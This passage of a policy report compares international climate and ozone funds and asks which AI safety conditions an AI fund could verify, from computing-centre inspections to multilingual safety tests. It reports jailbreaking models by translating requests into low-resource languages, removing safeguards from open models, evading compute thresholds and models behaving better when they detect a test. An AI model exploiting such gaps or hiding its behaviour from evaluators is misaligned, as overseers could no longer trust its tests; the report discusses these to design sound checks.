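| 2018 | 7,500 | Norway announced its last payment before the freeze |
| 2019 | 10,100 | New projects stopped |
| 2021 | 13,000 | Still frozen |
| 2023 | 9,100 | Restarted that January |
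| 2024 | 6,300 | Norway announced $60 million |

The areas are rounded figures from Brazil's space agency, INPE, which measures clearing by satellite. These independent data helped the arrangement because neither the bank nor the donors had to rely on reports from the projects.

Before the freeze, Norway agreed to pay $70 million for the 2017 results but was concerned about a more recent surge in forest clearing, MercoPress reported. Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019 and wanted to open more of the Amazon to farming and mining. Without the donors' agreement, his government abolished the committees that set the Amazon Fund's priorities and certified its results. It also proposed using some of the fund's money to compensate landowners. In August Norway withheld a payment of about $33 million. BNDES approved no new projects, and roughly 3 billion reais of donated money sat unused,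 though work under existing contracts continued.

Norway would have had little to pay for anyway, because clearing in 2019 was above the baseline. Withholding the money did not make the government comply again, and clearing rose by more than a quarter between 2019 and 2021. The donations had averaged about $120 million a year, while Brazil's farm exports were worth close to $100 billion, so for a government that wanted more farmland, *G* was far larger than *M*.

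The fund restarted because Brazil changed its own policy. In late 2022, the Supreme Court ordered the government to reactivate it, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored its committees on his first day as president, 1 January 2023. The number of contributors grew from three to ten, according to *Amazon Fund quadruples approvals and expands reach in climate finance push*, from COP30, the 2025 UN climate summit in Brazil. Agência Brasil's *Últimas notícias Amazon Fund* reports that the fund raised 726 million reais in 2023, the most since 2009, including 497 million from the United Kingdom.

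Deforestation in 2023 was still higher than in 2018, so these donors were probably responding more to the new government's policy than to its results. In November 2024, Norway paid $60 million based on a measured 31% fall in deforestation over one year, according to *Norway to provide USD 60 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation* (2024), published by Norway's forest initiative, NICFI. An earlier $50 million, promised in December 2023, took six months to reach a signed agreement, according to Rodrigues's *Norway allocates additional $50 mi to Amazon Fund* (2024).

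### Whether the payments changed deforestation

Norway's aid agency says that its contributions have helped reduce deforestation (Norad's *Strengthening the Fight for the Rainforest*). This is plausible, since the Amazon Fund paid for useful work, but the timing suggests that the payments were not the main cause. Clearing had already fallen by more than half from its 2004 peak by 2008, before the fund had paid for anything. *Deforestation slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2015) estimates that Brazil's own conservation policies prevented about half of the clearing that would otherwise have occurred between 2005 and 2009, after allowing for changes in crop and cattle prices, which also affect how much forest farmers clear.

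No study seems to have isolated the effect of Norway's payments on Brazil. That would be difficult with one country, several new policies and large swings in prices.

Guyana is a better test. In 2009, Norway agreed to pay it up to $250 million for keeping deforestation low, as part of REDD+, the UN's name for efforts to cut emissions from forest loss. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss*, compared Guyana with a weighted combination of similar countries. They estimated that tree cover loss from 2010 to 2015 was 35% lower than it would have been without the programme, and found that it rose after the payments ended. Gold mining causes most of Guyana's forest loss, and gold prices fell sharply in 2013, which could explain part of the difference.

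The strongest evidence comes from payments to individuals. In *Cash for carbon* (2017), Jayachandran and colleagues described an experiment in 121 Ugandan villages. In a randomly chosen half, forest owners could earn about $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. Each owner could decide alone whether to cut down a tree, and $28 was a lot compared with what the land could otherwise earn. A national government has to persuade or police thousands of landowners, and the payment it receives is a tiny part of its budget.

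### Who bears the risk

These funds divide the risk of failure in different ways. Suppose a forest programme costs $20 million and has a 0.7 chance of meeting its target. If a fund pays in advance and the programme fails, the fund loses $20 million and the recipient loses nothing. If the fund pays only for results, the recipient must put up the $20 million and loses it if the programme fails. To break even on average, the recipient must receive $28.6 million for success, or $34.6 million if it also waits two years for payment and discounts at 10% a year. A government that can't borrow the first $20 million can't take part, however large the reward. Brazil could take part because it already paid for its own police and satellite monitoring.

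Payment for results also exposes the recipient to the risk that the contributor won't pay on time. Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010 for cutting emissions from forests. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021 because it had still not received the first payment for results, $56 million for 11.2 million tonnes of avoided emissions. Norway paid after the two countries signed a new agreement in 2022.

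| Form | Who loses money if the work fails | What the fund could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation that an entity must renew | Nobody at this stage | The entity's own rules, and in one case its commitments on the rest of its portfolio |
| Conditions before the first payment, as in Nicaragua | Nobody, if the fund stops in time | Whether a harmful project went ahead |
| Tranches after checks, as in the Multilateral Fund | The fund, up to the tranches already paid | A country's total consumption |
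| Payment for results, as in the Amazon Fund | The recipient | How much a willing government earned, but not whether the next one would be willing |

The Green Climate Fund had its clearest leverage before it made the first payment on a project, and that leverage covered only that project's design. Norway used its payments to try to reduce deforestation across a whole country, but they gave it little influence over a government that didn't share that aim. Of the three, only the Multilateral Fund, which paid in tranches, both tied its payments to national totals and kept much of its leverage.

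A newer forest fund adds something like a penalty clause to payment for results. Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025, and Norway became co-chair in April 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway joins Brazil in leading innovative rainforest fund* (2026). The facility would invest contributors' money and use the returns to pay countries about $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest. A country would lose the payment on at least 100 other hectares for each hectare it cleared. At $4 a hectare, a country with 10 million hectares would earn $40 million a year and lose at least $8 million of it by clearing 20,000 hectares.

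Countries that have always protected their forests would also earn money, and nobody would have to estimate how much forest they would otherwise have cleared. But the payments depend on the investments doing well, and the deduction is about $400 for each hectare cleared. Where farmland is worth several times that per hectare, a government that wants farms would still have reason to allow clearing.

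## Who sets the conditions, and why recipients accept them

Norway's payments lost most of their influence over Brazil when a new government no longer wanted what Norway was paying for. A government is more likely to keep terms it regards as legitimate, meaning it accepts that whoever set them had the right to do so. It might accept this because it agreed to the terms, has a fair share in the decisions, or values the results. A fund can provide one of these reasons without the others. A health ministry may value a grant whose terms it had no part in writing, and a government with a vote on a fund's board may still wait years for money.

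### The London bargain

The 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of subsidies and technical information. China and India refused to join on those terms. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, examines their reasons. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs, at least 22 times as much per person as the rest of the world. India argued that the countries that had caused the problem should solve it.

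India also feared for its sovereignty. The first substitutes for CFCs were themselves temporary, and India worried about depending on foreign companies for chemicals it could not make. Indian critics spoke of "green imperialism", the use of environmental demands for economic or political gain.

The two countries could bargain because the treaty needed their participation. Together they had 35% of the world's people and, by 1989, 16 CFC factories. That year China proposed a global fund that developed countries would finance in full.

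The members of the Montreal Protocol met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990, and 42 governments that had not joined, including China and India, also sent delegates. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that several representatives asked for "financing without conditionality" and that developing countries preferred a fund run by an executive committee under the members' direct authority. One major potential contributor, unnamed in the minutes, wanted the World Bank to finance the investments and did not want the fund to become a precedent for other negotiations. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

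The day before the meeting ended, negotiators had still not settled how far developing countries' duties should depend on being paid. UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), a draft dated 28 June, gives two options in brackets, under which developing countries' obligations would either "be subject to" or "depend upon" the delivery of finance and technology. "Subject to" comes close to meaning that a country has no obligation if it receives no money, while "depend upon" sounds more like a statement of fact. The members chose "depend upon", and the final text, in UNEP's *Article 5*, applies it both to developing the capacity to comply and to making the cuts.

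They also agreed that a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Ozone Secretariat that it cannot meet a limit because the finance or technology was inadequate. The Secretariat sends the notice to every member, and the members decide what to do at their next yearly meeting. Until then, nobody can use the non-compliance procedure against the country, and the members can extend this protection. For example, a country that gave notice in March 2029 about its first HFC cut would be protected until that year's meeting. If the members then had to vote, the decision would need a majority of both developed and developing countries, so the developed countries could not reject the claim alone.

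On the last day, the Indian delegate said that the original text discriminated against developing countries but that the new one met many of their concerns. She promised to recommend it to her government, and the Chinese delegate made a similar promise. A year later the members welcomed China's announcement that it would join and raised the fund's budget to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament.

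Pfluger concludes that money and technology, together with the threat of trade sanctions, decided both cases. China's environment agency expected to gain authority by running the projects, whereas India's environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly, difficult and unpopular. India still joined, so a government can accept a rule it has little enthusiasm for.

### How the Executive Committee votes

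The London meeting also changed the treaty's voting rule. Under the 1987 text, a two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits for every member, including those that had voted against, if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of all consumption. Only developed countries could reach that half on their own. The new rule, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), required two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.

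The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee uses the same rule when it cannot reach consensus, according to UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. With all 14 members present, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from the seven contributors and four from the seven recipients. Four recipients can therefore block a new condition even if the other ten members vote for it, and four contributors can stop the recipients from removing one.

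Contributors do not get more voting power by paying more. Among the recipients, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have two seats each, and the seventh seat rotates among regions. The chair alternates every year between contributors and recipients. UNEP's page about the body, *Executive Committee*, describes the voting rule as a way of ensuring that "neither donors nor recipients dominate".

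The contributors' veto is somewhat stronger than the recipients', though. The Committee has to approve each tranche, so four contributors can hold up a payment and four recipients can't force it through.

Two less noticed rules in UNEP's *Annex IX* also protect recipients. The fund can't finance anything in a country, including a grant to a private company, unless the government agrees. The agencies that run the projects may consider only factors that relate to effectiveness and cost and are consistent with criteria the members have adopted. The World Bank therefore shouldn't make an ozone grant conditional on a change in electricity prices that it favours. IMF departments, by contrast, could each add their own conditions to a loan.

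In *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999), Biermann and Simonis call the equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

### Votes in the later funds

The Global Environment Facility had a less promising start. According to the GEF, 27 governments, only nine of them from developing countries, agreed in 1990 to set up a pilot of about $1 billion. Developing countries wanted a more democratic system than the World Bank's, which gives governments votes according to their share of the Bank's capital. While governments negotiated a new structure, ODI (1993), a London research institute, reported that not all developing countries were enthusiastic. Critics thought that the Facility's reliance on existing institutions would limit what it could do.

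The GEF's new structure of March 1994 replaced the Bank's weighted voting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025). Its founding document, reprinted in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), provides for balanced representation but also "due weight to the funding efforts of all donors". If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of members representing 60% of participating countries and 60% of contributions. Two governments that had given 25% and 17% of the money could therefore block a decision together, whereas on the Multilateral Fund's Committee they would need two more contributors to join them. Blocking a decision by number of countries would take 75 of the 186 participants.

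For its first years, the Green Climate Fund's Board, which has 12 members from each side, had no voting rule, so one member could block any decision. At a meeting in July 2018, members argued at length over the agenda and approved none of the 11 projects before them, and the executive director resigned. A year later the Board agreed that, as a fallback, a decision can pass with four-fifths of the votes unless four members from either side oppose it. Four members are a third of one side's seats on this Board but a majority of one side's seats on the Executive Committee, so a minority can stop a decision much more easily at the Green Climate Fund.

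Developing countries have a clear majority on the Adaptation Fund's Board. When the Board can't reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds vote with one vote per member, or 11 of 16, so recipients can come close to deciding alone. This made sense when the money was supposed to come from a levy on carbon credits, because no government had to give it. Since the levy's income collapsed, contributors who dislike the Board's decisions can give less.

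The table compares all six funds on consent, decisions and results.

| Fund | Did recipients consent to the rule? | Their share in decisions | Results they value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Yes, by ratifying limits on consumption | Half the seats; a majority of them can block | New equipment and trained technicians, usually within the treaty's deadlines |
| Global Environment Facility | Partly: treaties they joined use it, but the Council sets most of its rules | Half the seats; contributions also count in a vote | Mixed, since it pays for global benefits that may rank low at home |
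| Climate Investment Funds | Weakly: no treaty created them | Equal seats on the committees | Large investments, often through loans |
| Adaptation Fund | Yes, to the fund, but no limits on national conduct | A majority | Local protection, in small amounts |
| Green Climate Fund | Yes, to the fund, but no limits on national conduct | Half the seats; a third of them can block | Large grants and loans, which often arrive late |
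| Loss and Damage fund | Yes, to the fund, but no limits on national conduct | A narrow majority | None by November 2025, when it had paid nothing |

The entry for the Climate Investment Funds reflects how they began. World Bank directors approved one of these funds, the Clean Technology Fund (CTF), in July 2008, according to the governance framework of the CTF (2025). A country can still consent by applying for the money, but others have written the terms of the grant or loan.

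### Whether seats change where the money goes

Board seats may matter less than they seem to. Graham and Serdaru, in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (2020), argue that funding rules are as important to powerful governments as voting rules. Contributors have less need for extra votes if they can earmark money, or decide what their own contribution pays for. If a fund with equal seats raises $1 billion and contributors earmark $700 million, the board decides how to spend only the remaining $300 million.

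The Multilateral Fund limits contributors' control over how their money is used by letting each meet at most a fifth of its assessed share through its own projects. An AI fund that relied on voluntary gifts would be more exposed to such control, because a company or government could offer computing time on its own terms. Recipients could win half the seats on the steering committee that Guterres proposes and still have little say over those terms.

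The later funds' allocation rules are consistent with the balance of power on their boards. The Adaptation Fund, whose board reserves seats for small islands and the least developed countries, for about a decade capped each country at $10 million, regardless of its size. In 2005 the Global Environment Facility, where contributions count in votes, adopted a formula that rewarded countries partly for their policies and past performance, as contributors had asked. These are only two cases, and the funds also differ in purpose, so the boards may not be the cause.

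Evidence on trust is also thin. Pfluger thinks that voting on the Multilateral Fund's spending gave developing countries a real sense of power and kept them from falling under rich countries' financial control. Pfluger also thinks the money was easier for them to defend at home because the fund recognized that they deserved compensation for a problem they had not started. But the Green Climate Fund also gives recipients half the seats on its Board, and the Board deadlocked. One reason may be that it has no treaty limits to apply, so members bring disputes that the climate treaties left open into decisions about individual projects.

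The World Resources Institute's *Power, Responsibility, and Accountability* reviews ten international and national funds and treats power as only one part of legitimacy, alongside responsibility and accountability. A fund might divide its votes equally and still lose its recipients' trust if nobody is held responsible for late payments. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for countries that do not receive adequate finance may therefore matter as much as the voting rule.

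### The case against conditions set by rich countries

The Indian objections of 1990 apply to AI with few changes. In premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The poorest countries need computing power, data and training, and cannot pay for them.
2. A government in that position will accept terms that it would refuse if it had the money.
3. Contributors who know this and set terms anyway are exploiting the need.
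4. How a country governs AI in its own hospitals and schools is for its own government to decide, and terms written abroad take part of that decision away.

The conclusion is that conditions set by rich countries are wrong even if the recipient signs.

A recipient's signature does not rule out exploitation, because people often consent to being exploited. If a grant is worth $20 million to a country and the conditions cost it $19 million, the country gains $1 million by signing but still gets a poor deal. If the conditions cost $1 million and prevent harm to patients, it is hard to see how the country is being exploited. The third premise is therefore too broad. Need makes exploitation possible, but whether it happens depends on what the terms cost the recipient and whom they benefit.

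The justification for conditions with the best historical support is that recipients agreed to them by treaty. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after they had won a fund and a new voting rule. When the fund's Executive Committee withholds a tranche because a country's consumption is too high, it is enforcing a promise that country made to every other member. Four recipient countries on the committee could have blocked any condition they thought unfair.

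This reply is weaker for small countries. China and India could hold out because the treaty would have failed without them, but Trinidad and Tobago lacked that leverage. Its delegate asked in London for small islands to have an explicit place in decision-making bodies. The trade ban also pushed countries to join, so their consent was not entirely free. No worldwide AI treaty sets limits that recipients have accepted, so this reply cannot yet be used to defend an AI fund.

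Another reply is that contributors have duties too. Under the finance clause, a recipient can answer a charge of non-compliance by showing that rich countries did not meet their own obligations, so each side can hold the other to account. The clause also fits the idea, set out in the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Rethinking governance in international climate finance*, that climate money is restitution rather than aid, and that recipients should control how they use it. On this view, contributors are like debtors, who do not usually get to decide how their creditors spend the money they repay.

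In practice the duties are unequal. At the 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their 1991 and 1992 payments and unwilling to pledge more, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. A recipient that breaks its agreement can lose a fixed sum for every kilogram, but no comparable penalty clause applies to a contributor that pays late. The finance clause gives the recipient an excuse if the money doesn't arrive, but it doesn't make contributors pay.

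The restitution argument also carries over poorly to AI. Ozone grants repaid countries for fixing damage that others had mostly caused. An AI fund would pay for computers and training that recipients want for themselves, which looks more like ordinary aid. Contributors would then have a better claim to set terms, but recipients would have less reason to see the terms as part of a fair exchange.

The last reply is that some conditions protect the recipient's own people. If a health ministry must test a diagnostic system before hospitals use it, local patients benefit most, and they may have no other way to make the ministry test it. This reply is probably the most useful one for an AI fund because it does not depend on a treaty.

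This reply fails when the contributors also decide what counts as protection. India feared dependence on foreign chemicals, and a testing standard that only a few foreign AI companies could meet would create a similar dependence in the name of safety. The reply also does not cover conditions that mainly protect other countries, such as a requirement to guard a powerful model against theft. For those, a fund would have to rely on consent or on duties that also bind contributors.

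A fund can also meet part of the sovereignty objection by choosing which duties to make binding. Germanwatch's *Borrowing the Rulebook* (2026) recommends combining flexible goals with binding duties on procedure. An AI fund could, for instance, require a government to publish its test results but let it choose the pass mark, though the government might then set a very low one.

### What governments want from an AI fund

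The UN consulted for six months before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Governments would sign the grant agreements, so their ranking matters more to a fund than anyone else's. But the ranking treats rich and poor governments as one group, and it doesn't show how far behind safety came or whether governments would accept conditions. Some spending serves both capacity and safety. If a fund pays for an incident response team and requires the team to report, the country gains staff as well as a duty to report. But a government that ranked capacity first has good reason to object if the fund takes the cost of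 safety audits out of a fixed grant for computers.

According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, which do not include testing before release. The closest is human rights, particularly protecting children from AI-related harms. A condition on systems that children use, such as school tutoring software, would therefore probably meet less resistance than a general duty to test.

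In its statement to the Dialogue, the South Centre asked governments to carry out their multilateral commitments, "backed by financing & measurable progress". Those commitments include rich countries' promises, so contributors' progress would be measured too. Developing countries won something similar in 1990.

Agreeing on conditions at the UN will be slow. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas, and the General Assembly has so far mandated no sessions after that one. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments that wanted to adopt safety conditions by a majority of both contributors and recipients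 would first have to create a body that could vote.

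## Safety conditions on AI money that could be checked

Even a body with a fair voting rule would need a limit that outsiders can measure. The Multilateral Fund has one, measured in ODP tonnes (tonnes weighted by ozone depletion potential). An ODP tonne means the same thing in every country, and using fewer of them does less damage to the ozone layer.

The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that it appeals to regulators because outsiders can detect large training runs by their buildings and electricity use, governments can restrict chip sales, and the number of operations can be counted. But computing power is only a rough guide to harm, since a small chatbot that tells patients to take the wrong dose uses very little of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out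 that proof that someone kept a technical limit does not show that the limit dealt with the danger.

An AI fund would therefore need several smaller measures. The table lists nine candidates, graded by whether a fund could check them and how much harm they would probably prevent.

| Condition | Could a fund check it now? | Would meeting it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|
| **What the fund buys** | | |
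| Secure the funded computing centre | Yes, with an inventory and surprise visits | Somewhat, by preventing theft and resale |
| Keep records of who uses it | Yes, from billing records | Somewhat, by making misuse traceable |
| Limit very large training runs there | Yes | Very little at a small centre |
| **Government bodies** | | |
| Report AI incidents | Yes, with planted reports | Yes, if hospitals and schools take part |
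| Test systems before public use | Yes, in languages with enough digital text | Yes |
| Staff a safety office | Its staff easily, its work with more effort | Only if it tests something |
| **Whole countries** | | |
| Register large training runs | Mostly, for sites of about 10 megawatts or more | Very little where there are none |
| License powerful systems | The law easily, its use only partly | Unclear |
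| Join a treaty | Yes | Very little until a treaty sets limits |

### Checks on a funded computing centre

Suppose a fund spends $10 million on AI chips at $30,000 each, including their servers. The country receives about 330 chips, and the fund has their serial numbers. An inspector can check these numbers against the machines once a year and also make a surprise visit. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes too much labour to be continuous. The fund could also pay a security team to try to break into the data centre's network each year and record whether the staff noticed.

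Between visits, the chips' response times could help to show that nobody has moved them. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The method still needs some engineering, but Ansari cites an estimate that the few dozen servers required would cost less than $1 million over several years.

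A slow reply proves nothing, because a congested internet connection also causes delay. The countries with the worst connections would therefore set off the most false alarms, and each false alarm could lead the fund to pay for an unnecessary inspection. An inspection would cost $30,000 if it were priced like the Multilateral Fund's most expensive HFC checks on small countries.

Usage records are cheaper, because computing centres already keep them for billing. Each month the operator would list its larger customers, with their identities, their stated purposes and the chip-hours they used. Every quarter an auditor working for the fund would check a sample of the entries and compare the total with the electricity meter. A chip of this kind draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of cooling, so 120,000 chip-hours should take about 120 megawatt-hours. If the meter shows 200, the operator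 has a large gap to explain. (Idle chips draw some power too, so a small gap means little.)

A customer can evade these records by splitting a job between several accounts or providers. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for software that looks for disguised training runs when the centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of a centre's 1,000 jobs break the rules, and the software misjudges 5% of both rule-breaking and legitimate jobs, it will flag about 9 or 10 of the rule-breaking jobs and about 50 legitimate ones.

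A two-week shutdown of the centre after each alarm would cost about $220,000 in computing time at $2 per chip-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating more closely, and pausing the machines only in extreme cases.

The fund also has to limit the data it collects. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything users send to a large model adds only about 0.01% to the cost of running it, so cost would not stop the centre from keeping patients' questions indefinitely. They suggest short storage periods, storage within the country and exemptions for small users. Some recipient governments might use a list of customers to find out what journalists or opposition groups were doing, so the records should leave out the content of each job.

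A limit on training runs is just as easy to check at a centre this size, but it would achieve less. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each of the 330 chips manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole centre would need about 2.4 years to reach that number. A developer there could do more damage by slightly retraining a powerful model that anyone can download to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing power. Ansari also lists ways to deliberately stay under a threshold, such as training a small model to copy a larger one.

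### When a law passes and nobody tests anything

A fund has much less control over a health ministry than over a computing centre it paid for. With a ministry, the main danger is paper compliance, in which a government passes the required law or opens the required office and does nothing more.

Paper compliance benefits both sides, because the government gets its money and the fund's staff can report a success. If the condition only required passing a law, the fund can't penalise a government that passes the law but doesn't enforce it, because that government has met the condition.

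The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN set up to assess the evidence on AI, found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, including laws, codes of ethics and technical standards. These instruments rarely measure what happens in practice. Some have no measurement tools, and others count only inputs. The panel warned that governance risked "becoming symbolic". The milestones that Guterres proposed for debt relief also count inputs.

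Measuring results means asking for different evidence.

| Condition | Paper evidence | Evidence of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents | A law requires hospitals to report | The office answered 18 of 20 planted reports within three days |
| Test systems before public use | The ministry has published testing guidelines | An outside laboratory repeated a sample of the tests and got similar results |
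| Staff a safety office | The office has ten staff and a budget | It ran its own tests, and a ministry fixed or dropped a system because of them |
| Register large training runs | The registration form is online | The register agrees with cloud billing and electricity records |

The most useful thing to check about a safety office is what its staff can do without help. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, and recorded whether each institute had helped design the test and whether it had run the models itself. A fund could ask each office the same two questions every year. An office that only checks translations for a foreign institute does useful work, but its government can't test a system when that institute is busy.

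Testing also makes a good condition because it requires the recipient to do something rather than refrain from it. Baker and colleagues note that rules of this kind are easier to verify. A government can show that it ran a test more easily than it can prove that nobody in the country secretly broke a ban.

### Reporting incidents

The number of incidents a country reports is a poor measure of safety. A rise from 5 to 50 might mean that AI systems have become more dangerous or that hospitals have started reporting incidents. Governments would hide incidents if a fund rewarded low numbers and could invent them if it rewarded high ones.

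A fund can instead measure how well the reporting system works. An outside tester would send 20 realistic but invented reports a year, at random times and from cooperating hospitals and schools, and count how many the office logged and answered within three days. The tester would then tell the office which reports were invented so it could leave them out of its statistics. This would mainly take the tester's time and perhaps a day or two of the office's work.

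Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20. An office that handles 90% of its reports properly would fail about 4% of the time by chance, and one that handles half of them properly would pass less than 1% of the time. Because a good office could lose its payment by chance, the fund should send another 20 reports before it acts on a failure.

An office could pass by answering every report promptly without investigating any of them, so the auditor should also follow a few real cases to the end. Planted reports would not reveal whether hospitals were failing to report cases, but the auditor could check for this by comparing a sample of hospital complaints with the office's log. The auditor could also compare the log with the independent incident databases that the panel lists, from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though these probably miss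 many incidents in countries that get little international press coverage.

The EU will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems there to report serious incidents. A recipient could ask its suppliers for the same reports, which would add little work for systems they already sell in the EU.

### Tests in the languages people speak

A system that is safe in English may be less safe in other languages. The UN panel published a brief on AI capacity-building in November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that people can get around safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, those with little digital text for training AI. It also found that test sets made with native speakers let countries check how systems perform in their own languages and circumstances.

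*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a first check that took about two hours on one consumer computer. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the requests and another judged whether the replies were safe. On the 75 requests that the model could attempt in all six languages, it gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five. The rates in those five ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

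No native speaker checked the judging program's decisions, so some of the 35 may be mistakes. The result also comes from a single small model from 2024, but a poor country could run models of this size on its own computers. The gap has probably narrowed since the first studies. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, cites a 79% success rate for bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by translating requests into low-resource languages, compared with below 15% for widely used languages.

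A condition could require the health ministry to test every patient chatbot in each main language before release and once a year afterwards. Native speakers would write the questions and judge the replies, and the ministry would publish the share of unsafe replies. An outside laboratory would repeat a tenth of the test and compare the overall rates, since the replies would not match word for word. Models choose words partly at random, and rounding errors vary between computers.

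A test with more questions is less likely to wrongly pass or fail a system. Suppose a system passes if no more than 5% of its replies are unsafe. With 75 questions, a system whose true rate is 3% would fail almost one time in five, and a system whose true rate is 9% would pass about one time in twelve. With 600 questions, each error would happen less than 1% of the time. If two native speakers each spend 15 minutes on every question and three minutes on every reply, 600 questions take 360 hours per language, which costs $5,400 at $15 an hour.

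Wrongly failing a good medical system harms patients. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. If a similar tool finds 100 patients a month who need treatment, a three-month delay means 300 people find out late. A quick retest with new questions would limit the harm.

Suppliers could evade the test by giving the ministry a safer version than the one patients use, or by training the system on the questions. Testers should therefore use the ordinary app without warning and keep the questions private. According to the panel, some models may also detect a test and behave better than usual. This would be harder to prevent, but testers could also check a sample of real conversations after release, with patients' names removed.

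A test like this would not yet work in some languages. *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), says that nobody can yet test AI systems systematically for safety in most low-resource languages, because a system's answer to a dangerous request means nothing unless it understood the request. A model that doesn't understand might pass by replying with nonsense. UNDP recommends working in stages, starting with whether the system can read the script and understand simple sentences.

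A grant could follow those stages and bar a system from high-stakes work in any language where it fails the early ones. According to the panel, machine translation for Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides".

Besides protecting patients, this condition pays local people and leaves the government with a test set it can use on the next supplier.

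### Registering large training runs

Conditions on a whole country cover activity that the fund did not pay for. A government might, for example, have to register every training run above 10²⁵ operations. Developers would report the computing power they planned to use, and the government would update the register every quarter. Once a year, an international inspector would compare the register with cloud companies' billing data, electricity records and satellite images.

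Satellites can find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites that have about 10,000 high-end chips, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling at a site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

At the same speed per chip as before, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month, and 1,000 chips in under ten months. A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore exceed the EU's threshold within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

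Power monitoring could lead a fund to mistake other work for AI training, because cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and university campuses can also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. Ansari found no published figures for how often this happens. A fund that wrongly accused a government of hiding a data centre would damage its relations with that government, even if it apologised later, so it should ask for an explanation before making any public accusation.

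Better methods are still years away. Ansari sorts 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed. Counters inside chips that record how much computing each chip has done would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If the work started in 2027, grants could not rely on them before about 2032.

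For most tier 0 countries, a duty to register such runs would impose almost no burden and achieve almost nothing, because nobody there trains models of that size. A licensing law has the same weakness, and a regulator could also comply only on paper by approving every application. Joining a treaty is the easiest condition to verify, but no worldwide treaty sets limits on AI, and joining a smaller group can signal a political choice. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. A contributor that required recipients to join a rival group, or to stay out of China's, would be asking for political loyalty more than safety.

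### Standards that change during a grant

An AI test can go out of date within a year, well before the end of a grant that might last four years. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the UN panel. Safety tests also become less useful once models have been exposed to the questions.

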